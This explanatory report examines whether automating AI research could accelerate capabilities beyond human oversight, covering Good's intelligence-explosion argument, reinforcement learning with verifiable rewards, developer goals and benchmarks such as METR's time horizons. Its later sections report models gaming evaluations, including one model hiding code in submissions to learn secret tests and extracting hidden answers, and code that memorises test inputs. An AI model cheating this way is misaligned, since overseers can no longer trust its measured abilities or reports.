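# Would automated AI research accelerate AI capabilities beyond human oversight?

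## What does it mean for AI to build better AI?

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of artificial intelligence research and development. At the low end, a researcher asks a chatbot to fix a line of code. At the high end, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement, which is called recursive self-improvement. The leading companies are somewhere in between. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on.

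In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss where automating AI research might lead. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Participants still broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration is possible and worth preparing for. The fear is that research could move so fast, with so few people taking part, that nobody could understand, check or stop it.

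### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most are large language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn input text into output text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text and code. After each batch of predictions, a training program adjusts the weights slightly to make those predictions more accurate. By the end, the network has learned a great deal about grammar, facts and programming, but it only continues text and does not reliably follow instructions or complete tasks.

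Later stages of training supply that. Developers usually show the model examples of requests with good responses, then turn to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Human raters or another model can give the score. For some tasks, such as writing code, a simple program can do it by checking whether the code passes its tests. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward.

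Much of a developer's research effort goes into experiments that come before the big training run. Researchers test a change, such as a different network design or a new mixture of data, on small models. If it helps, they keep it and check whether it still helps at a larger scale. They also evaluate the finished model for capabilities and dangerous behaviour.

All this takes data, computing power ("compute") and people's time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides compute by use. Training compute is used to build the model, experimental compute to try out ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including those that work as research assistants. The research yields algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple measure is the compute needed to predict text as well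 as GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better methods reduced this amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

That number is why people are interested in automating the work. If AI systems could find such improvements themselves, the same chips would produce better models, which might then find the next improvements sooner.

### The work that AI would have to take over

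"Research" covers many different jobs, and AI is better at some than at others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to list them in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list, modelled on the US government's database of occupations, divides a frontier company's work into more than sixty tasks under six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

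Roughly, deciding means choosing the questions and dividing the compute among them. Designing means planning an experiment that could answer a question. Building means producing the code, datasets and test environments. Running includes watching a training run for signs of trouble, but Epoch AI also includes maintaining large clusters of chips and keeping a released model available to users. Analysis means making sense of the results, including unexpected ones, and communication means passing them on to the people who will choose what to try next.

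Toner and colleagues divide the work more coarsely, by job title. Research engineers write code, fix bugs and collect data, while research scientists form hypotheses, rank ideas and interpret surprises. Scientists rely heavily on research judgement, also called research taste, which is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, trust the right results and drop dead ends. Anthropic says people still have the advantage in this area, for now.

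Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the output. At 5, people have little or no involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. A deeper limitation is that the list describes how people do AI research now. Automated researchers might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing memos to one another, and might make progress in ways that no list of human tasks would include.

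### Good's argument and its missing step

The classic case for expecting a runaway process comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people should want this, and the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

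The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument premise by premise and identified its most crucial assumption, which Good took for granted. He calls it the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, one generation of machines might be 10% more intelligent than its makers, the next 5% more intelligent than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still design a better one, as Good said, but intelligence would end up only about 21% above its starting point, however long the series ran. With a steady 10% gain per generation, the fiftieth generation would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the makers of the first.

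There is good reason to expect diminishing returns of some kind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Thorstad's main example is computer chips. Their capacity kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by using vastly more labour and money.

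The chip example also suggests the best defence of Good's argument. Chip makers had to find and train more human researchers, whereas automated researchers are programs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that numerous copies could work in parallel around the clock for as long as there is compute to run them. Better software could then increase the number of researchers as well as their quality. Chalmers also thought the argument deserved to be taken seriously, because the proportionality thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough steps to far exceed human intelligence. The outcome therefore depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement, and neither Good's argument nor the fishing analogy can settle that.

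### Four things that share a name

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in quite different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found definitions so loose that almost any technology would qualify, because tools have always helped people make better tools. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own. Others use it for the acceleration that might follow. Much of the disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement "has begun" comes from mixing up these meanings, so it helps to distinguish four things.

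| Term | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | AI speeds up parts of the research, and people do or direct the rest | Whether AI could ever do the rest |
| Full automation (recursive self-improvement in the strict sense) | AI systems do all the work of producing their successors, including the choice of what to try | Whether progress gets any faster |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up even if researchers, chips and other outside inputs stop growing | How long the acceleration lasts |
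| Intelligence explosion | A very fast, self-feeding rise in capability; in formal models, growth without limit in finite time | Where physical limits would end it |

AI research can be fully automated without accelerating. Suppose a company replaces its whole research staff with AI systems and buys no more chips, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. If the first doubling takes 12 months and every doubling requires three times as much research as the last, the next three take 18, 27 and about 40 months. Progress slows even though AI systems do all the research. Toner and colleagues call this kind of outcome a "fizzle".

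If each doubling instead required only one and a half times as much research as the last, the doublings would take 12 months, then 9, then a little under 7, and in theory an endless series of them would fit into four years. That would be an intelligence explosion, at least until the company reached some physical limit. The two cases have the same degree of automation but differ in how quickly ideas get harder to find, compared with how much each idea adds to the research effort. The formal models express that comparison as a threshold.

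Acceleration does not require full automation either. Cunningham and colleagues' definition holds the number of human researchers constant, but that number need not be zero. In principle, a company could keep its staff, have each person direct a growing volume of AI work, and see progress speed up year after year. Even once AI could replace its researchers, a company might keep them because of regulation or slow adoption.

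Even if AI progress does accelerate, the gains might be limited to a narrow range of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that gets better at optimising AI software from AI that gets better at economically valuable work in general. The workshop's participants disagreed about how closely the two are linked. Some thought it obvious that a system able to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data, or long trial and error, in each new field.

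### What people would need in order to keep control

Human oversight here means people's ability to understand what AI systems are doing in research, check it, and correct or stop it in time. Chan and colleagues similarly define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Time matters because, as Toner and colleagues stress, faster progress makes it harder for people to notice a dangerous development and intervene.

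Each of the three abilities can fail while the others remain. Staff stop understanding the AI's work when its results rest on mathematics that none of them can follow, or when engineers have been away from hands-on work so long that they no longer know their own systems. Checking can fail because there is too much to review, even if each item is easy to understand. Anthropic has had a mild form of this problem, as human code review became a bottleneck once AI began to write most of the code. A company in that position can wait for its reviewers or review less. Stopping in time can fail if a team finds a serious flaw in a model only after that model has helped to train the next one.

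Automation can both widen and narrow what Chan and colleagues call the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. More experiments and higher stakes increase the need for oversight. But AI systems leave far more extensive records of their work than human researchers do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which its employees would never accept. People who no longer write code could spend that time on review, or they could spend it making models more capable, which would widen the gap. A company can also decide that oversight costs too much.

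### The chain of claims

For AI research to run beyond human oversight in the way that Good's argument suggests, with progress feeding on itself, all of the following must be true:

1. Developers are trying to automate AI research, and put serious effort into it.
2. Models can carry out the research tasks that people set them.
3. Models can also choose good questions and judge results, or people can supply that judgement without holding up everything else.
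4. Research as a whole gets faster, and not just the writing of code.
5. Each improvement adds more to the research effort than the growing difficulty of the work takes away.
6. Shortages of chips, electricity, data or time for experiments do not halt the process early.
7. People fall behind in understanding and checking the work, even with AI tools to help them.
8. Neither developers nor governments slow the process in time.

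A milder version of the worry doesn't require AI progress to keep speeding itself up. If automation made AI research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, this wouldn't formally be an explosion, but companies and governments would still have one year to absorb advances that would otherwise have taken ten.

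## Are developers concentrating on coding and mathematics in order to automate AI research?

Language models became good at programming and mathematics sooner than at most other kinds of work. Some people who follow the field think this is deliberate, and that the leading companies start with the skills AI research uses because they want AI to do that research. If they are right, the models' early strength in these skills is evidence that developers are seriously trying to automate research. However, these skills may simply be the easiest to train, and companies may have prioritized coding because customers pay for it.

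### The argument from coding and mathematics

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of the argument. It is a story that imagines, month by month, how AI might develop at OpenBrain, a fictional company racing against American rivals and a Chinese one. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because the more of its research it can automate, the faster it can go. The resulting model is "good at many things but great at helping with AI research". In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this partly to OpenBrain's decision to train these skills, and partly to the large codebase it had to use as training data and the ease of giving automatic feedback on code.

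A blog essay, *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), makes a stronger claim about intention. It argues that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate a single job, that of the AI researcher. Suppose a company can spend a year making its model better at either drafting contracts or AI research. Improving it at AI research would speed up every later project, including contract drafting, so the essay argues that the research should come first. It makes an exception for work that earns money or attracts investors and staff.

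The same essay suggests why a model's strengths might now reveal its developer's priorities. It says that most progress between 2019 and 2023 came from training on broad data from the internet, which made models better at nearly everything, whether or not anyone had aimed for it. More recent gains have depended on data and practice tasks that someone has to choose carefully and pay for. If a model is now much better at fixing software than at teaching children, that is partly because of what its developer chose to work on.

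Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter about AI research, argues in *Automating AI Research* that a model that programs well can already do much of the work of AI research, because "AI systems are instantiated via software and software is made out of code". He thinks most progress in AI comes from unglamorous engineering, in which people enlarge some part of a working system, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. If he is right, a model could advance the field without being especially original.

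The connection with mathematics is looser. Machine learning uses a lot of it, but few AI researchers spend most of their time proving theorems. In an early 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said he saw "a definite transfer from mathematical reasoning to AI research". He added that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or in other theoretical fields. Their backgrounds suggest a link, but people who are good at mathematics tend to be good at other things too, and a model's abilities need not go together in the same way.

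### How verifiable rewards train a model

With a verifiable reward, a program scores the model's attempts. For example, the model may have to write a function that merges overlapping bookings for a meeting room. The developer has prepared tests that the model does not see. In one test, the bookings are from 1 to 4, 3 to 6 and 8 to 9 o'clock, and the correct output is 1 to 6 and 8 to 9. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random. A program runs each solution in a sealed-off environment and gives it 1 point if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight pass.

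One common method compares each attempt's score with its group's average. The average here is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, so in the simplest version each passing solution gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the word sequences in the passing solutions slightly more probable and those in the failing solutions slightly less probable, in proportion to these numbers. It then moves on to the next task.

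Nobody labels what the good solutions got right. Perhaps both began by sorting the bookings by start time. Training on this task reinforces that step along with everything else in the two solutions, including clumsy parts that didn't affect the result. Over many thousands of tasks, though, useful steps appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, and the effects of reinforcing irrelevant steps tend to cancel out. A model can learn this way to test special cases, or to abandon an approach that isn't working, without anyone writing an example for it to copy.

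For mathematics the checker can be even simpler. A developer can ask a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a number, and a program compares only that number with the correct answer, 400. A lucky guess therefore scores as well as a sound argument. To have the reasoning checked too, the developer can ask for a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step.

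The tasks have to be at the right level of difficulty. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Mathematics suits the method well because, as Pachocki said in the interview, problems can be as hard as you like and still have a definite answer. A developer can therefore keep giving the model harder problems.

Writing business plans, by contrast, is a skill with no automatic check. Judging a million plans at half an hour each would take a specialist 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, and another specialist would disagree with many of the verdicts. A second model could judge the plans much faster, but training would then reward whatever that model scores highly, which may not be what makes a business succeed. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published by OpenAI, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that current training methods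 usually improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to measure objectively.

Coding is only partly checkable, however. Tests can show that the function returns the right bookings, but they are a poor guide to whether another engineer could understand and extend it. Pachocki thinks it is much easier to tell whether a model has solved a mathematics problem than whether it has produced good software. A model can also cheat, for instance by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Unless someone notices, the cheating solution gets full marks and training reinforces it. Clark gives this as one reason it is hard to train AI systems not to lie and cheat.

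AI research includes both kinds of task. Clark's example of an easily checked one is designing kernels, the low-level code that tells chips how to carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. A program can confirm that a kernel gives the right output and time how long it takes. Choosing research ideas is harder to check because, as the newsletter The Attack Surface puts it, there is "no answer key" to which hypotheses will turn out to be promising. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D* expects developers to apply reinforcement learning to this choice anyway, with a reward for the whole sequence from idea through code and experiment to result. This would be difficult because results are few and arrive long after the idea.

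Pachocki doesn't think the boundary is fixed. Even a precisely stated mathematics problem becomes open-ended if it takes a year, since it is far from clear what to do on the first day. He therefore thinks that long tasks and hard-to-evaluate tasks pose largely the same problem of teaching a model to recognise partial progress, and he is optimistic about solving it. For now, verifiable rewards explain progress in research engineering much better than progress towards a complete automated researcher.

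### What developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI has been the most explicit about this goal. In autumn 2025 it set itself targets of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), the company has made the second target its "North Star" for the next few years, bringing together its work on reasoning, agents and the inner workings of models.

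OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it had met the first target. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki had explained earlier that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how precisely someone has to specify the task. An intern could try out a particular idea for improving a model, while a full researcher could start from an instruction as vague as "go improve model capability".

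OpenAI has been less clear about what it aims to build by 2028 than about the date. It describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision, which would fall short of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. In a more modest plan released in June 2026, the company expected only that AI systems might be doing a considerable part of its research alongside its staff by March 2028, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). OpenAI could meet that goal without anything like a fully automated researcher.

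The best evidence of developers' intentions comes from *An Alien Mind*, in which Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that the company could make its models better at mathematics research by giving the subject more attention. It does not prioritise this because it sees more urgency in recursive self-improvement and in automating research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend.

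This confirms the claim about intention but counts against the mathematics half of the argument from coding and mathematics. OpenAI is holding back effort from mathematics research because it is trying to automate AI research. The two might still be consistent if mathematics was useful for training early on and has since become less useful. Pachocki said something similar in the interview. He said mathematics had been the guiding measure for OpenAI's reasoning models and still had some value, but the company was turning to models that would be useful in the real world.

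A developer can want to automate research without wanting the fastest possible acceleration. Pachocki says he isn't arguing that greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice, especially in the short term, and OpenAI does not consider rapid recursive self-improvement necessarily desirable. Apart from competition, the company's main argument for going ahead is that an automated researcher could work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI.

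These statements are partly advertising. 新智元 noted that OpenAI released its June plan on the same day that it confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing. Talk of an automated researcher may appeal to investors and recruits regardless of how much effort the company puts into building one. Pachocki's remark about mathematics is harder to dismiss because he was describing a trade-off, and a company is unlikely to promote itself by admitting that it has neglected a prestigious field.

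The other large American developers have committed to less. In one essay, Anthropic describes handing a growing share of AI development to its own models, but it sets no date for a fully automated researcher and calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable". The company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Clark finds Google DeepMind the most cautious of the three, and quotes its position that the automation of alignment research "should be done when feasible". Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that Google is also exploring whether models can keep learning after their training ends. Axios counts this as recursive self-improvement, although a model that learns from experience cannot necessarily design its successor.

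Some startups exist only to automate AI research. Richard Socher, who founded Recursive Superintelligence, summed up the argument from coding for Axios as "AI is code, and AI can code". He later told TechCrunch, in *RSI is the new AGI* (2026), that the company wants to automate the whole process of thinking up, implementing and validating research ideas. Clark puts the company's funding at $500 million and mentions another startup, Mirendil, that wants to build "systems that excel at AI R&D". In Japan, Sakana AI has set up a laboratory for self-improving AI, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI*. These companies are American and Japanese, so their announcements don't show what Chinese developers are planning.

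### Easy to train and easy to sell

None of this shows that developers chose coding and mathematics *because* they wanted to automate research. Pachocki explains OpenAI's focus on mathematics mostly in terms of measurement. At first its models could not solve simple problems. Later they could, but they still failed at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. The models always had a visible gap to close, so it was obvious what to work on next.

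The history of games supports this technical explanation. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, although automating AI research did not require a program that could play chess. Games were attractive because a program can check which moves are legal and who has won. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios that the real world is "way messier". Programming and mathematics are closer to the tidiness of games than most paid work is, so developers might have started with them even if they had never thought of automating their own jobs.

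The commercial explanation is that programmers are a good market. They are expensive to employ, can adopt a new tool quickly, and soon find out whether it works. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little prompting, also use a great deal of computing power, which AI developers can charge for. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* (2026) explains that subscriptions and usage-based prices let customers spend more as they find more value. The company presents its own researchers' reliance on agents as an example of what customers could do.

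OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day at the prices it charges outside customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. Programmers elsewhere may use far less, but even a fraction of that amount would make coding agents worth building for a company with no interest in automating research.

But sales do little to explain what OpenAI's researchers were doing before 2026. Pachocki said in the interview that coding products had been secondary to the company's main priorities, and that most of its research had targeted future technology and drifted away from its short-term product plans. The company had only recently refocused its products on those capabilities.

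There is also evidence that the leading developers did not all share the same plan. In 2025 FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the *AI 2027* timeline forecast, checked whether companies were behaving as the scenario assumed. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, only Anthropic focused strongly on using coding agents to speed up its own research, while the others put consumer products first. "Everyone serious" was therefore an overstatement in 2025, though OpenAI's statements in 2026 bring it closer to the truth.

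The exception for earning money makes the claim in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D* hard to refute. Research needs chips, and almost any successful product brings in money that can buy them. A company could spend most of its effort on a shopping assistant and still count as working towards automated research.

### What would tell the explanations apart

All three explanations predict progress in coding, so that progress cannot settle which one is correct. Skills that fit only one explanation are more revealing. The entries below are rough judgements.

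| Skill | Easy to check automatically? | Large market? | Useful for AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Research in pure mathematics | Often | No | Somewhat |
| Drafting contracts | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Choosing which AI experiment to run | No | No | Yes |

The effort developers put into each skill is better evidence of their priorities than how quickly the skill improves. General training can improve a skill that nobody targeted, and an easily checked skill may improve quickly on a small budget while a difficult one barely improves on a large one. OpenAI's decision about mathematics research is informative because it concerns effort. If ease of training had determined the company's priorities, mathematics would have been an obvious place to spend more.

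*Slow takeoff for AI R&D* predicts a period of a year or two in which publicly available models do much worse at work unrelated to AI research than they could if developers gave that work proper attention. OpenAI's conduct does not entirely fit this prediction. Pachocki describes a "deep investment" in ChatGPT's ability to give health information, which has little to do with AI research. Commercial or charitable motives explain that investment better than a plan to automate AI research does.

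By contrast, a developer that spent heavily on training models to choose experiments would almost certainly be trying to automate its own research, because few customers outside AI companies want this skill and no program can easily score it. One sign would be a company recording what its researchers do all day and training models to imitate them, which the essay suggests as a possible method.

Release decisions could also indicate why companies build coding models. A company that builds them mainly to sell loses money each month it withholds a finished one, whereas a company in a research race might prefer to keep it from competitors. CSET, the Georgetown centre that held the 2025 workshop, found that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers, and 17 expected companies to keep the best systems for coding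 and AI research for internal use, according to Exploring ChatGPT's *AI Isn't Just Improving* (2026). But a delay of a few weeks could just as well come from safety testing or a shortage of chips. Only a long delay in releasing a strong coding model, with no such obstacle, would be good evidence of a company's motives.

### Does the motive matter?

Whether developers intend to automate AI research may not matter for much of the work involved. By early 2026 OpenAI was using Codex, a coding agent that it also sells, for most of its own programming. An agent that can find a fault in a bank's software can probably help find one in a training run. Income from customers also pays for chips that can run experiments. Developers could therefore automate a large part of AI research as a side effect of selling programming tools.

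Motive matters more for the parts of research that can't be checked automatically and that few customers want, especially deciding what to try next. Progress there will probably depend on developers wanting it enough to fund it. Motive also affects how easily a company could stop automating AI research. A company that trained its models for customers could agree not to use them to design their successors and lose little business. A company that believes, as Pachocki does, that automated research is the only way to stay at the frontier would expect to lose its place there unless its competitors stopped too.

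## How well do models carry out AI research tasks that people have set?

A developer can automate AI research only as far as its models can do the work. The easiest work to test is work for which people have already chosen the goal and how to score the result. On several tasks of this kind, the best models now match or beat skilled people, often after being far behind them about a year earlier. But nearly every test compares models with a different standard of human work, ranging from what one researcher can do in an afternoon to a whole company's finished product.

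### Making training code faster

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. It gives the model a program that trains a small language model, and asks for the program to run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Its score is how many times faster the final version runs than the original.

Clark reports in *Import AI 455* that Claude Opus 4 averaged 2.9x in May 2025. Opus 4.5 reached 16.5x that November, Opus 4.6 reached 30x in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52x in April. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x, and it now calls Claude superhuman at this part of the work.

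Because speed-ups multiply, a fairer way to compare Claude's 52x with the researcher's 4x is to count how many times each halved the running time. Claude's speed-up is a little under six halvings and the researcher's is two, so Claude isn't thirteen times as good. The researcher's result also reflects a day of work at most, and Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could do in a month.

As Anthropic points out, the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. A 52-fold speedup on this test therefore does not mean that the company can now train its next model 52 times faster. The test program runs on an ordinary processor, whereas developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, with code that engineers have been improving for years. Suppose such a training run spends 80% of its time on calculations that are already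 close to the chips' limits. If an AI system made everything else 50 times faster, the whole run would be only about 1.24 times faster. The test is more useful for comparing one model with the next, because the task has stayed the same.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a similar loop on code that was already good. In Autoresearch, his small project released in March 2026, a coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model briefly, and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the predictions improve and undoes it if they don't, then tries another. Karpathy reported that in about two days an agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These also worked on a larger model, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

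Karpathy, an expert, had already tuned this code by hand. 11% is probably a better guide than 52x to how much an agent can improve well-maintained code, although the gain may be smaller on a frontier company's code, which many more engineers have already tried to improve.

An agent can keep trying changes to a program for as long as someone pays for them. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed measuring this ability in money, with an "expenditure horizon". The Decoder describes it as a way to calculate when an agent becomes more expensive than a person. The idea is roughly that an agent finds the first improvements for a few dollars, but later ones take more and more attempts. If the agent's costs rise faster than a person's, then above some budget the money is better spent on people. A model could therefore make large early gains and still have a short expenditure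 horizon.

METR illustrated the expenditure horizon with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Its analysis did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends than its predecessor and needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. If so, Opus 5 should have a longer expenditure horizon than its predecessor.

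In practice, people and models usually work together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). People using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour Opus 4.6 result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This figure is easier to interpret than Anthropic's multiple because it measures the researcher's time. But it compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either model than alone.

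### Longer and longer tasks

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, covers a wider range of technical work than speeding up programs. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

To find a model's time horizon, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and times them on each task. It then runs the model on every task six times. Longer tasks are usually harder, so METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. If the curve falls to 50% at tasks that take people two hours, the model has a two-hour horizon, though the model normally finishes those tasks much sooner.

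A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison were new to each task, and an engineer who already knew the code would probably have been faster. Two hours of work on METR's tasks may therefore be equivalent to less than two hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

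According to Anthropic, its best model could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The length of task that models can complete, known as their time horizon, used to double about every seven months and has more recently doubled about every four. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, though METR warned that its test tasks were too short to give reliable measurements above that level.

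METR then added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates, which makes the latest readings less reliable than the early ones.

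Cheating can make a reading almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon then depended on how METR counted these attempts:

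| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it never did. METR also considered other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

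Even for honest models, the exact horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. If METR's human times were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

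Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent models' progress somewhat more impressive, because their gains have come in the harder range above 30 minutes.

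The type of task matters at least as much as its length. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, even though the highest measured horizons were still well under a working week. One task was to recreate a 16,000-line program. The original program defined what the copy should do, so the agent never had to decide what would count as success.

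### Training a better model

Other benchmarks cover particular parts of research. Clark collected several whose scores rose quickly:

| Benchmark | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported bug in real software | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| CORE-Bench | Rerun a published paper's code and answer questions about the results | About 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
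| MLE-Bench | Do well enough in a past machine-learning competition to earn a medal | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |

MLE-Bench has the clearest human comparison of these, because its medals depend on how well the original entrants did. CORE-Bench tests a more basic skill, rerunning someone else's experiment, and one of its creators declared it solved after the 2025 result.

PostTrainBench is harder because an agent has to carry out a whole stage of building a model. The agent receives a small pretrained model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. It has ten hours and a single GPU, the type of chip most developers use for AI, to make the model as good as possible at one benchmark. The benchmark might cover mathematics, programming or health questions. The agent must find or create training examples, choose a training method, run it, and work out what went wrong. Its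 final score is a weighted average over four small models and seven benchmarks.

The human baseline is 51.1%, the score of the finished versions that the small models' own developers released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, and Opus 4.6 led with 23.2% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that Opus 5 scored 34.1% and Fable 5 scored 41.8% later in the year. The startup Intology then raised Opus 5's score to 44.7% without changing the underlying model, by using Locus, its software for organising a model's research. An ordinary test can therefore underestimate what a model can do, and Clark thinks most tests of automated AI research do.

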